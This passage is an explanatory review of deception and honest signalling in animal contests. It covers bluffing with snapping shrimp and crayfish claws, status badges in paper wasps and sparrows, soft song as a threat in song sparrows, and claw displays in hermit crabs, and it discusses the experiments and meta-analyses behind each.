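An animal can also mislead rivals by choosing when to display. The big-clawed snapping shrimp, *Alpheus heterochaelis*, has one greatly enlarged claw, which a male holds open as a threat. Larger shrimp usually win contests, and claw size generally increases with body size, so a rival can roughly judge a male's size from his open claw.

The relationship isn't exact, and Hughes (2000), in *Deception with honest signals*, used the inexactness to look for bluffing. She first worked out the claw size expected for each body size. The difference between a shrimp's actual claw and the expected one is its signal residual. Suppose that claws are normally 40% as long as the body, and take three males that are all 30 mm long:

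| Actual claw | Expected claw | Signal residual | Body length the claw suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6 mm | 12 mm | +1.6 mm | 34 mm |
| 12 mm | 12 mm | 0 | 30 mm |
| 10.4 mm | 12 mm | −1.6 mm | 26 mm |

A 32 mm rival is larger than all three, but if it judges by the claw, it will mistake the first male for the larger animal. Some claws will be larger than expected in any population, so this mistake alone is not evidence of bluffing. If all three males displayed equally often, the errors would cancel out and the display would be accurate on average.

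Hughes found that male snapping shrimp whose claws exaggerated their body size opened them more often than other males did when facing a superior competitor. She saw this both when she showed them a detached claw and when she staged contests between live shrimp. Hughes calls it deceptive use of an otherwise honest signal.

In the example, suppose that the three males display in 80%, 50% and 20% of contests. The average residual among displays is +0.64 mm, so a displaying male looks, on average, 1.6 mm longer than he is. A rival could correct for this exaggeration of about 5%, and could also assume that a male that keeps his claw closed is probably smaller than he looks. Selective display would still help the first male, because rivals that corrected for the average would judge him to be 32.4 mm long.

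Contests involving males with larger claws relative to their body size were long and highly escalated, as expected if a rival mistakes a smaller male for an equal and keeps fighting. This also suggests the bluff often fails to end the contest quickly, so a male that exaggerates may face more dangerous contests than he would with an ordinary claw.

Other researchers took up the method, including Briffa (2006), in *Signal residuals during shell fighting in hermit crabs*. Whether exaggerators have positive or negative residuals depends on what the researcher is predicting. Hughes predicted claw size from body size, so exaggerators have positive residuals, but studies of crayfish usually predict strength from claw size, so exaggerators have negative ones.

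### When a misleading claw may not be a bluff

Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that a large claw, even one that pinches weakly, might make a crayfish better at pushing or harder for an opponent to grab. If so, a male with large, weak claws would exaggerate the strength of his pinch but not necessarily his fighting ability.

The ten fights between slender crayfish can't rule this out because the opponents were similar in size. They show that strength helps when size is equal, but testing whether size also helps would require fights between males with different-sized claws. In staged fights among male virile crayfish and red swamp crayfish, Graham found that claw size predicted the winner and claw strength did not, as one would expect if large claws are useful for more than pinching.

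The same objection applies to snapping shrimp, because Hughes measured competitive ability by body size. A male with an extra-large claw may fight better than his body size suggests, which would also explain why he displays more and why his contests escalate. If he is bluffing, he should win no more of these escalated contests than other males of the same body size. Fig wasps of the genus *Philotrypesis* are a clearer case. Graham describes an unusual type of male whose jaws are 50% larger than expected for his body size. These males mostly threaten, and when they do fight, they perform poorly and suffer more injuries than typical males.

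Graham also objects that some researchers have inferred bluffing from a poor match between claw size and strength, without watching any contests. A claw can mislead a rival only if rivals respond to its size, and virile crayfish seem not to. Claw size accounted for only 8% of the variation in strength among males, so by the same bell-curve calculation the larger-clawed of two males would be stronger only about 59% of the time. Of 97 staged same-sex contests, 49 led to physical contact. Whether a crayfish fought or fled depended mainly on which animal had the larger body, and little on claw size. Once a fight began, body size and claw strength both helped, but body size had twice the effect.

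Graham then compared three stream-dwelling species, which fight, with three burrowing species, which dig with their claws and do not defend territories. If the mismatch between size and strength had evolved for bluffing, it should have been greater in the species that fight, but it was slightly greater in the burrowers. The published version, *Distinguishing between unreliability and dishonesty* (2021), points out that chance variation in development, genetic drift or environmental limits can also weaken the link between size and strength.

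Unlike virile crayfish, male slender crayfish decide whether to escalate by comparing claws, so a male with large, weak claws probably gains from his rivals' mistake. But if burrowing crayfish also have claws whose size is an unreliable sign of strength, and don't use them to threaten, the weakness could have come before the threats, and slender crayfish may simply have benefited from it.

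## Status badges in wasps and sparrows

Large, weak claws take resources to grow and slow a crayfish down. Some animals carry a sign of strength that takes almost nothing to produce and is no use in a fight. *Plumage colouration as a signal of social status* (Senar 1999) contrasts a patch of colored feathers with the horns of mountain sheep, which help a ram win. Biologists call such a patch a status badge. It is a conventional signal, meaning one that takes little to produce and is linked to its meaning only by how receivers respond.

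The biologist Sievert Rohwer proposed in 1975 that badges explain why birds in some winter flocks look so different from one another. Two strangers at a food source could compare badges, and the weaker could leave without a fight. But a weak bird could apparently make others defer to it by growing a few more dark feathers, which it would keep all winter.

One possible answer is that other animals make a false badge harmful to wear. This would be a receiver-dependent cost, which arises only from how others respond. Webster, Ligon and Leighton (2018), in *Social costs are an underappreciated force for honest signalling in animal aggregations*, explain how to distinguish this from the cost of producing a signal. If receivers impose the cost, a bluffer should be attacked more than its rivals, and a false badge that no other animal sees need not harm its wearer.

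### Paper wasps with repainted faces

In spring, queens of the paper wasp *Polistes dominula* (*P. dominulus* in older papers) fight over rank as they start their nests. Several queens may share a nest, and the dominant one produces most of the offspring. The queens have yellow faces with black markings. Among the North American wasps Elizabeth Tibbetts studied, those with more broken-up markings tended to be dominant.

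In 2004 Tibbetts and James Dale used model paint to make some wasps look higher or lower in rank, and painted others without changing their facial pattern. According to Science News' *Paper wasps object to dishonest face spots*, rivals became more aggressive toward wasps whose spots didn't match their rank. Discover reports that this happened whether the face overstated or understated the wasp's rank.

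Tibbetts and Izzo (2010), in *Social Punishment of Dishonest Signalers Caused by Mismatch between Signal and Behavior*, suspected that rivals detect a false facial pattern from the wasp's behavior. They altered faces and behavior separately in queens from around Ann Arbor, Michigan. They painted some faces so that the pattern fell in the most formidable-looking quarter of the population, and painted others without changing the pattern. To change behavior, they gave some queens six doses of methoprene over two weeks and gave the rest only the solvent. Methoprene mimics juvenile hormone, which makes queens more dominant.

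Each treated queen then spent two hours with an untreated queen of nearly the same weight, from a site at least 5 km away. An observer who did not know the treatments counted mounts, bites and grapples on video. There were 81 trials, about 20 for each combination:

| Treatment | Attacks received | How rank was settled |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither changed** | Few | Usually stable |
| **Stronger-looking face** | More | Winner and loser more often swapped |
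| **More dominant behavior** | Few | More contests left unsettled |
| **Both** | Few | Usually stable |

Wasps with a strong-looking face therefore received extra attacks only when they behaved like ordinary wasps. Differences this large between the four groups would arise by chance in about one experiment in 77. The evidence is weaker for the most informative comparison, between wasps with only a false face and wasps with both changes, because its p-value was 0.035 and Tibbetts and Izzo did not correct for making several comparisons.

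Losing a fight may also weaken a bluffer. Science Focus' *Paper wasps punish rivals with poker faces* describes a 2016 experiment in which wasps with dishonest faces had less juvenile hormone after a fight, while their opponents had more. If the hormone affects behavior as it did in 2010, a beaten bluffer will act even less like the wasp she appears to be, and her next rival should expose her more easily.

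### Sparrows with dye, hormones or both

Rohwer had run much the same experiment on birds more than thirty years earlier. Harris's sparrows spend the winter in flocks, and the older birds have more black on the crown and bib. When Rohwer dyed pale first-year birds to look like adults, undyed first-year birds at first avoided them, according to Stanford University's *Bird Badges*. The dyed birds then began to dominate the undyed ones.

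Dye worked less well against birds that really were dominant. In experiments published in 1977 and 1978, Rohwer and a co-author dyed some low-ranking Harris's sparrows, gave others testosterone to make them more aggressive, and gave a third group both treatments. Senar reports that only the third group rose in the hierarchy and beat dominant birds. Birds given only dye suffered more attacks than before.

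In 1982 Peter Caryl suggested a rule that would produce all three results. When a rival's looks and behavior disagree, an animal should believe the less impressive of the two. Animals have little reason to seem weaker than they are, so the less impressive cue is more likely to be true. By this rule, a bird should treat a rival as strong only if it is both dark and bold, and as weak if it is dark but timid or bold but pale.

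However, the early experiments are open to other explanations. Rohwer returned the treated birds to their original groups, where their companions may have recognized them as subordinates. If the dye made them unrecognizable, they would have been newcomers facing established residents, who usually have the advantage. There is also no evidence that testosterone controls aggression in winter flocks, so the injections may have made the birds behave as if they were defending a breeding territory.

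### White-crowned sparrows that got away with it

Experiments on white-crowned sparrows, close relatives of Harris's sparrows, gave a very different result. Adults have black-and-white striped crowns, and young birds have duller brown-and-tan ones. Fugle, Rothstein and colleagues showed in *Signals of status in wintering white-crowned sparrows, Zonotrichia leucophrys gambelii* (1984) that the birds use crowns to judge the rank of birds of different ages and sexes. In *Experiments on the Control of Deceptive Signals of Status in White-Crowned Sparrows* (1987), Fugle and Rothstein tested whether a bluffer would suffer when real adults were present.

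Researchers caught 50 young female sparrows, the lowest-ranking class, at two sites in California. They painted 20 with adult male crowns and 20 with ordinary young crowns, left ten unpainted, and watched them feed in wild flocks for about two weeks. The bluffers, those with adult male crowns, won 11 of 31 encounters with other young birds (35%), compared with 4 of 52 (8%) for the other females. All the young females lost every encounter with adults. Adults did not single out the bluffers, attacking them 12 times when 12.8 attacks were expected by chance.

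In captivity, the bluffers did even better. Each of two aviaries held five of them, four or five young females with ordinary crowns, and a mixture of adults and young males. In the second aviary, all five bluffers outranked all five of the others. Young males drove the ordinary females away 56 times and the bluffers only once. In the first aviary the bluffers did not rank significantly higher, but adult males attacked them about 16 times each, compared with 23 times for each ordinary female. (One of the five bluffers died four days before the end, which accounts for part of that gap.)

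Paint alone probably worked here because the bluffers still acted like young females when an adult approached. Encounters in these flocks nearly always last less than a second because the weaker bird withdraws immediately, so a bluffer could defer to adults while taking food from birds of its own age. Fugle and Rothstein add that food was probably scarcer for the Harris's sparrows in Rohwer's studies, which might have made dominant birds less willing to tolerate a rival.

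The effect of a badge also depends on whether the birds know each other. Fugle and Rothstein's birds fed in flocks of often more than 100, where few could have known each other individually. *Manipulating badges of status only fools strangers*, by Chaine, Shizuka and colleagues, reports that altering the gold and black head badges of golden-crowned sparrows worked on strangers but not on familiar flockmates. A bird that has already beaten another can judge it better by that result than by its badge.

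But familiarity can't explain the wasps' behavior, because they were strangers and still detected the false faces. Tibbetts and Izzo point instead to the stakes. Wasps rely on the face, accurate or not, in brief meetings over something of little value, but they test the rival when the prize is large or the contest is long. Animals have good reason to test each other when they have two hours to settle which queen will dominate, but not when they are competing for a few seeds.

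Torbjörn Järvi and Marten Bakken avoided some of these complications in an experiment on great tits by using motorized stuffed birds, whose behavior could not give away a bluff. They put the models at a feeder and had them turn and display at any live bird that approached. The visitor fled only when the model's black breast stripe was wider than its own. Senar considers such tests better evidence that birds read the badge, because putting a live painted bird into a group tests both whether others respond to the badge and whether they can expose a false one.

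### The house sparrow's bib

These experiments show that some animals respond to badges, but animals benefit from responding only if badges predict rank reasonably well. Textbooks long used the black bib of the male house sparrow as the standard example. A 2007 meta-analysis of nine small studies found a medium-to-large link between bib size and dominance.

Sánchez-Tójar, Nakagawa and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-analysis challenges a textbook example of status signalling and demonstrates publication bias*, repeated the exercise with 13 published studies and six unpublished datasets. The unpublished data covered about 410 males, nearly as many as the roughly 440 in the published studies. Where they could get the original records, they recalculated each group's ranking by the same method. They measured the link as *Zr*, which is close to an ordinary correlation when the link is weak. A *Zr*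 of 0.1 is small, 0.31 medium and 0.55 large.

| Data | Average link between bib and rank (*Zr*) | Pairs in which the larger-bibbed male ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| **Published** | 0.41 | 63% |
| **All** | 0.23 | 57% |
| **Unpublished** | −0.09 | 47% |

The last column is a rough conversion that assumes both traits follow a bell curve. A rival that judged by bib size would do only slightly better than chance. The plausible range for the combined figure is −0.01 to 0.45, so the bib might be useless or moderately informative. The published link also weakened over the years and was close to zero in recent studies.

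Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues don't attribute the whole gap to researchers hiding disappointing results, since some of the unpublished data had never been formally tested for a link with bib size. Small samples probably contributed. The typical group had six birds, and the published tests had only about an 8.5% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. With so little power, a statistically significant result usually overestimates the true correlation.

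Most of these studies may have tested the bib in the wrong setting. Badges should matter most between strangers, but researchers have to watch the birds in a group meet repeatedly to rank them, and by then the birds know each other. Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues recognize this difficulty but had no data to resolve it. The link between bib size and rank was no clearer when they looked only at openly aggressive encounters. The bib may also serve mainly to attract females. If bib size indicates little about fighting ability, there is no honest signal to explain, and a low-ranking male with a large bib isn't bluffing.

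Cervo and colleagues (2008) and Green and colleagues (2013) questioned whether the paper wasp's facial markings work as a badge, and the later study reported no evidence that the markings were adaptive in the wild. *Geographic Variation in the Status Signals of Polistes dominulus Paper Wasps* (Tibbetts, Skaldina and colleagues, 2011) described how the markings differ from place to place. This variation might explain the conflicting findings, since markings that predict rank in Michigan may not do so elsewhere.

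In 2024, Ruckman and colleagues seemed to restore support for the general idea. They combined 74 studies of color and aggression in many kinds of animal, found that darker or more extensively colored animals were more aggressive, and concluded that status badges were the most likely explanation. Sánchez-Tójar and D'Amelio (2026) reexamined the data in *Fifty Years Later, and We Still Don't Know About Badges of Status* and found a coding error. They also found that the literature search had missed all 13 published house sparrow studies. When they checked 11 of the 74 studies against the original papers, they found problems with eight.

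After these corrections, the average correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.19. It was still statistically significant, but the results varied so widely that a new study could plausibly find a strong link in either direction. The sample also included domestic dogs and sea anemones, which are very unlikely to be judging each other's badges. Sánchez-Tójar and D'Amelio, who are running their own meta-analysis, conclude that it is still unsettled how widely status badges occur. Evidence that a particular species uses a badge therefore has to come from experiments on that species.

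### Punishing a cheat or testing a rival

Researchers often describe the attacks on repainted wasps as punishment. *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment* quotes a biological definition of punishment, in which an animal responds to a harmful act by harming the offender, which discourages the offender from repeating the act. An adult wasp can't change her markings, so an attack can at most discourage her from competing for rank.

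To keep badges honest, punishment must also benefit the animal that carries it out, for example by making the same bluffer easier to deal with at later meetings. A wasp that attacked bluffers only to make bluffing rarer would take all the risk of the fight but share the benefit with every other wasp in the area, so it would do worse than a wasp that left the punishment to others.

If the attack is a test, the private return is obvious. A queen that meets a formidable-looking rival who acts weak has a good chance of winning, and so gaining a rank that she would have given up had she trusted the face. Tibbetts and Izzo themselves favor this view and treat the harm to the bluffer as a by-product. (Rohwer had a similar thought about birds. One that looks dominant but acts feebly may be ill, and so easy to drive from food.)

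The 2010 results fit testing better. Wasps that behaved more dominantly but had an unimpressive face were also mismatched, yet rivals attacked them no more than they attacked untreated wasps. Their contests lasted longer, as expected if an opponent looks beatable but does not give up. Wasps with false faces also changed rank often, which suggests that rivals first accepted the face and then discovered it was misleading.

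Other evidence could reflect either punishment or testing. *Real-time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal* describes an experiment on a cooperative fish with a dark stripe on its face. Fish with artificially darkened stripes received 2.6 times as much aggression as controls, and fish with paled stripes 1.5 times as much. The extra aggression could be punishment of any false signal. But rivals also attack fish that look weak because they look easy to beat, so testing could account for both results. In the 2016 wasp experiment, rivals harassed bluffers for longer after the fight. This looks more like punishment, unless the winner was still securing a rank she might lose again.

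An experiment could distinguish punishment from testing by changing what the attacker stands to gain. A queen whose rank is already secure has little reason to test a weak stranger whose facial markings signal strength. If she still attacked that stranger more than she attacked an equally weak one whose markings signaled weakness, the case for punishment would be much stronger.

### Who pays for the test

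Testing badges is often unrewarding because most impressive ones are genuine if the system is working. Suppose that 5 of every 100 wasps with strong faces are bluffing. A rival that tests all 100 wins a prize from five and gets into trouble with the other 95. By the same calculation as for pushes between crabs, testing is worthwhile only if the loss from each test is less than a twentieth of the prize's value.

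Animals can test badges much more efficiently if they pay attention to behavior. Suppose that four of the five bluffers hesitate when a rival approaches, but only four of the 95 strong wasps do, perhaps because they are ill. Half of the hesitant wasps are then bluffers, and testing one is worthwhile if the expected loss from testing is less than half the value of the prize. Only one of the other 92 is a bluffer, so a sensible rival leaves them alone. Rivals therefore test most of the bluffers but few of the strong wasps. These invented figures show why a badge can still be useful to animals that sometimes check it.

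The rival that makes the test bears its cost, along with the few strong animals that it tests by mistake. Weaker rivals, which keep deferring to strong faces, benefit without taking part, because the tests hold down the number of bluffers that they defer to. As in Gardner and Morris's model of mantis shrimp, though, some bluffers should remain, because testing stops being worthwhile once bluffs are rare. (Formal models set out more exactly when such cheap signals can be honest.)

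Rohwer also suggested how badges could stay honest without birds detecting bluffs. If dominant birds fight mostly with others that look dominant, a weak bird with a dark badge will get into fights that it can't win. These fights harm all dark-badged birds, but they harm the weak ones more. The evidence that dominant birds fight this way is mixed, and Fugle and Rothstein did not find the pattern in the white-crowned sparrows they studied.

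Tests deter bluffing only if failing one does enough harm, so a soft mantis shrimp has more reason to bluff when it can run away. A white-crowned sparrow that hops away from an adult loses only a seed, but a paper wasp that loses a long fight over rank may lose much of her chance to reproduce.

So tests by rivals can't easily explain why young white-crowned sparrows don't grow adult crowns. Laubach (2013) still described successful bluffing in this species as potentially "cost-free". Fugle and Rothstein suggested that a bright crown might attract predators, which inexperienced young birds would be less able to escape. Senar doubts that a little more black makes a bird much easier to see, and thinks dull crowns may have evolved to mark a bird as young, sparing it aggression from adults. But the painted females lost that mark and drew no extra aggression. Following larger numbers of painted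 and unpainted young birds through a whole winter would show whether the bluffers die sooner.

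## Signals of the will to fight in hermit crabs and songbirds

An animal can mislead a rival about its body, with a false badge or a weak claw, or about its will to fight, by threatening an attack it isn't prepared to make. A healthy male with good weapons is bluffing if he threatens a rival over a scrap of food that he would give up at the first sign of resistance. Measuring his claws won't reveal this bluff, so a researcher has to find out what he would have done next.

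In *Communication By Agonistic Displays* (1979), Peter Caryl looked for the link between threats and later attacks. He started from Maynard Smith's war of attrition, a contest of persistence, and considered how it applies to animals that can attack as well as display, assuming that attacking reduces an animal's fitness more than displaying does. He found that bird displays predict attack poorly and, as Hurd notes, that different displays of the same species preceded attacks at broadly similar rates. The similar rates count against the idea that a bird gives a series of increasingly serious warnings.

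Later reviewers found a weak but consistent link between threats and escalation, and even a weak link can be worth acting on. Suppose a rival attacks in 10% of encounters without a display and 30% of encounters with one. The prize is worth 1, and being attacked is worth −4. Staying is then worth an average of 0.5 against a silent rival (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4) and −0.5 against one that displays (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4). The animal should therefore leave when it sees a display, even though 70% of displays are not followed by an attack.

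### Threats that nobody has to carry out

When a threat succeeds, the rival leaves and no attack follows. Suppose 100 birds threaten their rivals, each ready to attack if the rival stays, and 70 rivals leave. Only 30 attacks follow. A researcher who counted attacks would conclude that the threat was false 70% of the time, and would judge a more effective threat to be even less honest.

A sender can also change its mind when it sees the reply. Two neighboring songbirds might dispute a spot on their boundary. One threatens, the other answers with a stronger threat, and the first gives way because the spot isn't worth a fight with such a determined opponent. The first bird may have been ready to fight a less determined one, so its threat wasn't necessarily a bluff.

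To tell a bluff from a change of mind, one has to know what the sender would have done if the rival had given it no new reason to back down. Imagine three birds that give the same threat:

| Sender | Rival leaves | Rival stays but does nothing more | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Determined** | No attack | Attacks | Attacks |
| **Changes its mind** | No attack | Attacks | Retreats |
| **Bluffer** | No attack | Retreats | Retreats |

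The second and third birds behave alike if the rival leaves or advances. They differ only if it stays where it is.

A rival that stays after being threatened is more likely to be strong, because weak rivals are more likely to leave. If half of all rivals are strong, and a threat drives off 80% of the weak ones and 20% of the strong ones, then 80% of those that stay are strong. A bird willing to fight a rival picked at random might sensibly avoid one that stayed, so a single retreat is weak evidence that its threat was a bluff. A better test is to present the same unmoving rival to many birds and see whether those that threaten go on to attack more often than those that don't.

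Displays will predict attacks only loosely, even when no animal is bluffing, if resolve varies in ways that rivals can't see. Hurd gives the example of a territorial male that is more willing to fight when the female nesting on his territory is fertile. Suppose he follows a certain display with an attack 60% of the time when she is fertile and 20% of the time when she isn't. If she is fertile during half of these displays, an intruder that can't tell whether she is fertile should expect an attack after 40% of them.

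### A rival that stays put

Researchers often study territorial birds by playing recorded song from a loudspeaker, which the owner treats as an intruder. But a recording gives him nothing to attack, which Akcay, Tom and colleagues identify in *Sing Softly And Carry A Big Stick* as one reason few studies had shown that supposed threats predict escalation. Adding a taxidermic mount, a stuffed bird of the same species, solves this problem. Because the mount neither leaves nor advances, it also gives researchers the best conditions for telling a bluff from a change of mind.

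Searcy, Anderson and Nowicki (2008), in *Is bird song a reliable signal of aggressive intent?*, recommend provoking a bird into displaying, giving it the chance to attack a model, and then testing whether its displays predicted whether it attacked. They had already done this with song sparrows (*Melospiza melodia*), small North American songbirds whose males defend territories. They played song on each male's territory for one minute and recorded his behavior for five minutes. Then they brought out a taxidermic mount as the model and played more song. Of the 95 males, 20 attacked the mount.

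Most of the singing did not help predict which 20 males would attack. During the first five minutes, attackers did not clearly differ from the other males in how fast they sang, how often they switched between song types, or whether they answered the intruder with the same type of song. In the minute before an attack, the only singing that predicted it was a very quiet kind that researchers call soft song. How close the male came to the loudspeaker predicted an attack in both periods, so a rival could learn a good deal from the owner's position alone.

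Soft song therefore gave only about a minute's warning. If a male's readiness to fight rises and falls during an encounter, even an honest signal will soon be out of date.

The uninformative songs didn't fit Maynard Smith's argument very well either. He expected a display to lose its meaning because every contestant would end up giving the same one. The sparrows' songs varied from male to male, but the variation had little to do with which males attacked.

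Mark Laidre and Sandra Vehrencamp suggested that the test needed a more realistic model. A stuffed bird can't respond to a threat, so the method could miss songs that matter only as part of an exchange. For example, a male might match his rival's song and attack only if the rival matched him in return. Searcy and colleagues replied that it was not yet known whether a more realistic design would change the results. The objection is a reason for caution about the songs that did not predict attack, but it does less to weaken the evidence for soft song, which predicted attack even without a reply.

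According to Baker (2012), researchers using this design have found that quiet vocalizations predict attack in the song sparrow and three other species: the swamp sparrow, the black-throated blue warbler and the corncrake.

### Why the serious threat is the quiet one

A song sparrow's ordinary, loud song carries across several territories and keeps other males out. *Soft song is a reliable signal of aggressive intent in song sparrows* (Templeton, Akçay and colleagues, 2012) mentions males that lost their voices to viral infections and then lost their territories. In an earlier experiment on another species, a researcher surgically silenced males, and rivals ignored them at first but eventually replaced them. But loud song consistently fails to predict attack, perhaps because a male sings it whether or not he faces an intruder.

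Soft song is 10 to 30 decibels quieter than ordinary song, and a listener more than 10 or 20 meters away generally can't hear it. Some soft songs are just quiet versions of a male's ordinary songs. Others, called warbled songs, include very low and very high notes, lack the usual trills, and never occur at full volume. Males usually mix the two kinds.

A quiet threat is odd, since one would expect a louder one to be more intimidating. Searcy and Nowicki (2006), in *Signal interception and the use of soft song in aggressive interactions*, proposed that singing quietly benefits a male by keeping other birds from listening in. Whatever the reason for it, the low volume means that a male has to be near his rival to be heard, which exposes him to attack. (Formal models treat this vulnerability cost as one way to keep a cheap threat honest.)

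Soft song takes little effort to sing, so a male with no intention of fighting could presumably sing it too. Rivals might deter such bluffing by responding more aggressively to soft song than to loud song. Anderson, Nowicki and Searcy (2007), in *Soft song in song sparrows*, tested this by playing both to territorial males, and concluded that such retaliation does not keep soft song reliable. They also played soft song to females, whose responses gave no sign that it is used in courtship.

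Templeton and colleagues thought the earlier experiment might have missed the effect. It had no mount for a male to attack or direct his signals at. It also compared loud song with quiet versions of the same song, and quiet versions with warbled song, but never loud song with the mixture of the two soft types that males actually sing. They therefore ran another experiment with 18 males in Discovery Park, Seattle. They lured each male to within four meters of a mount by playing his own song, waited another minute, and then played either loud song at 80 decibels or mixed soft song at 60 for up to ten minutes. Each male heard both, at least two days apart.

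The males spent more time within half a meter of the mount when it "sang" softly, and they waved their wings at it more, which is another threat in this species. They also sang fewer loud songs (0.48 per minute, compared with 1.28 in the loud trials) and more soft ones (2.35, compared with 1.89). The soft share of their singing grew mainly because of the drop in loud songs.

The evidence on attacks is weaker. Four males attacked the mount in both trials, ten in neither, four only when it sang softly, and none only when it sang loudly. Chance alone would produce a split as uneven as four to none about one time in eight.

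The recordings differed in content as well as volume. The loud ones contained only the male's own songs, while the soft ones included warbled songs taken from other males. A male might have been reacting to the warbling, or to another bird's voice. Playing warbled songs at several volumes would help separate these explanations, though a loud warble would be unnatural.

Templeton and colleagues conclude that retaliation maintains the reliability of soft song. Their results suggest that a male who sings softly can expect a rival to come closer, but that would deter bluffing only if it harmed males unwilling to fight more than willing ones. The harm probably also depends on the opponent, since more than half of the males in the experiment never attacked. In *The receiver-dependent cost of soft song*, Anderson, Searcy and colleagues (2012) asked whether all males respond more strongly to soft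 song or mainly the most aggressive ones.

According to *Aggressive Signaling in Song Sparrows and Other Songbirds*, western song sparrows use soft song and wing-waving as part of a hierarchy of signals that conveys increasing degrees of threat. This at least fits the idea of a series of warnings, which Caryl's data seemed to rule out.

### Males that threaten too much or too little

Some males threaten more than their later behavior justifies, and others attack with hardly any warning. Çağlar Akçay, Elizabeth Campbell and Michael Beecher asked whether these mismatches were random or consistent in individual males. UW News' *Signalers vs. strong silent types* (2013) reports that they tested 69 males in Discovery Park between September 2009 and May 2010, and again in spring 2011. They played each male his own songs, which provoke as much aggression as a stranger's, according to Ball's *Birds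 reveal a new facet of their personality* (2013).

The researchers scored each male's aggression separately from his signaling. The aggression score was based on how close he got to the loudspeaker and how often he flew around it looking for the intruder, and the signaling score on his soft songs and wing waves. Both scores were consistent from one test to the next. A male's aggression in the first season also predicted whether he would attack a mount more than a year later, so the aggression score seems to be a reasonable measure of his willingness to fight.

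They then compared how much each male signaled with what was usual for a male of his aggressiveness. If males with a certain aggression score typically sang two soft songs a minute, a male with that score who sang four would be an over-signaler and one who sang none an under-signaler. Hughes used the same method on snapping shrimp claws. These differences were also consistent, and Akçay and his colleagues proposed that they reflect a second personality trait, called communicativeness.

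An over-signaler in this sense is not necessarily a bluffer. The method compares each male with the average male, so it will find over-signalers in any population where signaling varies, even if every male carries out his threats. An unaggressive male that sings a lot of soft song is probably bluffing, but an aggressive male that sings even more than other aggressive males may just be emphatic. To show that over-signalers bluff, researchers would have to find that they attack a mount less often than other males that sing as many soft songs.

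Under-signaling is harder to explain, because a male that gives no warning passes up the chance to win without a fight. Ball reports two suggestions. Under-signalers may be so likely to win that threatening isn't worth the trouble, or they may be bad at using the signals.

A later study makes the second suggestion less likely. *The fitness consequences of honesty* (Akçay 2015) compared the males' scores with how long they survived on their territories. Unaggressive males survived longer if they sang more soft song, while aggressive males survived longer if they sang less of it. If under-signaling were just a mistake, we would expect it to harm the males. But the study only observed the birds, so under-signalers may have survived longer because they were healthier to begin with. Survival is also only one of the factors that determine how many offspring a male leaves.

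This partly matches Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons's model of mantis shrimp, in which the weakest animals have the most to gain from a threat. In the model, however, the strongest animals also threaten, whereas the most aggressive sparrows seem to do better by keeping quiet. The difference may arise because aggressiveness isn't the same as strength. Számadó compares the sparrows to a different outcome, from a model of cost-free signals, in which honest and dishonest animals coexist among both the strong and the weak.

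It is puzzling that soft song still predicts attack if males that signal unreliably survive better. Part of the explanation may be that most of the mismatch in this population comes from aggressive males that signal too little, which makes the signal less reliable but not as much as bluffing would. Suppose that 40 of every 100 males would attack an intruder, and that only 20 of them sing softly first, along with 6 of the 60 that would not attack. A soft-singing male then attacks 77% of the time (20 of 26), and a male that doesn't sing softly attacks 27% of the time (20 of 74). Soft song is therefore a strong warning, but an intruder that hears none could still be attacked. If 30 of the 60 unwilling males sang softly instead of 6, soft-singing males would attack only 40% of the time, and the song would be a much less useful warning.

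But that doesn't explain why unaggressive males don't sing more, since those that do seem to live longer. Akçay leaves this question to future research. An experiment could help by using a mount that advances whenever a male sings softly. If it drove off the unaggressive over-signalers but not the aggressive males, that would suggest that intruders' responses normally limit the bluffing.

### Hungry crabs and exposed crabs

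The sparrow studies infer a male's resolve from what he does next. Researchers working on the common hermit crab, *Pagurus bernhardus*, have also changed the crabs' resolve directly. A hermit crab protects its soft abdomen by living in an empty snail shell. It threatens rivals over food and shells by raising or extending its claws.

Laidre and Elwood (2008), in *Motivation matters*, studied crabs deprived of food and concluded that claw extension is an honest signal of hunger. Hunger doesn't make a crab a better fighter, and prolonged hunger presumably makes it a worse one. But food is worth more to a hungry crab, so the crab should take greater risks to get it. A well-fed rival that sees the extended claws has good reason to leave, even if it is stronger.

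A crab's willingness to fight also depends on how badly it could get hurt. In *Vulnerability and reliable signaling in conflicts between hermit crabs*, Laidre (2007) varied how much of the crabs' soft abdomens was exposed and watched them compete for food. The more exposed crabs were reluctant to claim the food, often retreated when threatened, and refrained from threatening others, although their claws were no weaker than before. Laidre concludes that a threatening posture can be a reliable guide to a crab's intentions even though it takes almost no effort to produce, because a crab that is too vulnerable to risk a fight tends not to adopt it.

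This is the opposite of what happens in mantis shrimp, which threaten most when their shells are soft. The prize may explain the difference. A soft mantis shrimp that loses its cavity has to go out among predators without armor, while a hermit crab that gives up some food has lost only a meal. A rival may also be able to see that a hermit crab's abdomen is exposed, whereas an intruder facing a mantis shrimp apparently can't see that its shell is soft. Repeating the experiment with different amounts of food, and with the exposed abdomen hidden from the rival, would show which matters more. (It would also be worth checking that the exposed crabs weren't simply more interested in finding a better shell than in eating.)

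Contests over shells are more complicated because the two crabs end up in different roles. The crabs first display their claws at each other and may grapple. The crab that wants the other's shell then grips it and raps its own shell against it in bursts. The defender pulls back inside and holds on until the attacker gives up or drags the defender out.

Arnott and Elwood (2010) found in *Signal residuals and hermit crab displays* that crabs with large claws for their body size presented them for longer. Body size affects fighting ability in this species, so the crabs displayed most when doing so exaggerated their fighting ability, as Hughes's snapping shrimp did. However, claw size does not predict the winner, as Elwood, Pothanikat and Briffa (2006) had also found in *Honest and dishonest displays, motivational state and subsequent decisions in hermit crab shell fights*.

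Contests with more claw display were more likely to involve grappling and less likely to turn into shell fights. Arnott and Elwood suggest that a displaying crab is signaling that it is unwilling to back off, or to withdraw into its shell and accept the passive role of defender. If so, a crab with oversized claws could mislead its rival about its size while accurately signaling how it intends to behave.

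Misjudging a rival's size may still affect these contests. In contests that became shell fights, the smaller crab tended to have larger claws for its body than in contests that stopped earlier. Arnott and Elwood take this to mean that the claws interfered with the opponent's assessment. That is a little hard to reconcile with their other results, since crabs with large claws displayed more and contests with more display were less likely to become shell fights. Claw size and claw display may affect a rival differently. Varying hunger or shell quality among crabs with equally large claws would help to separate the two effects, because only the crabs' motivation would differ.

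### When the opponents know each other

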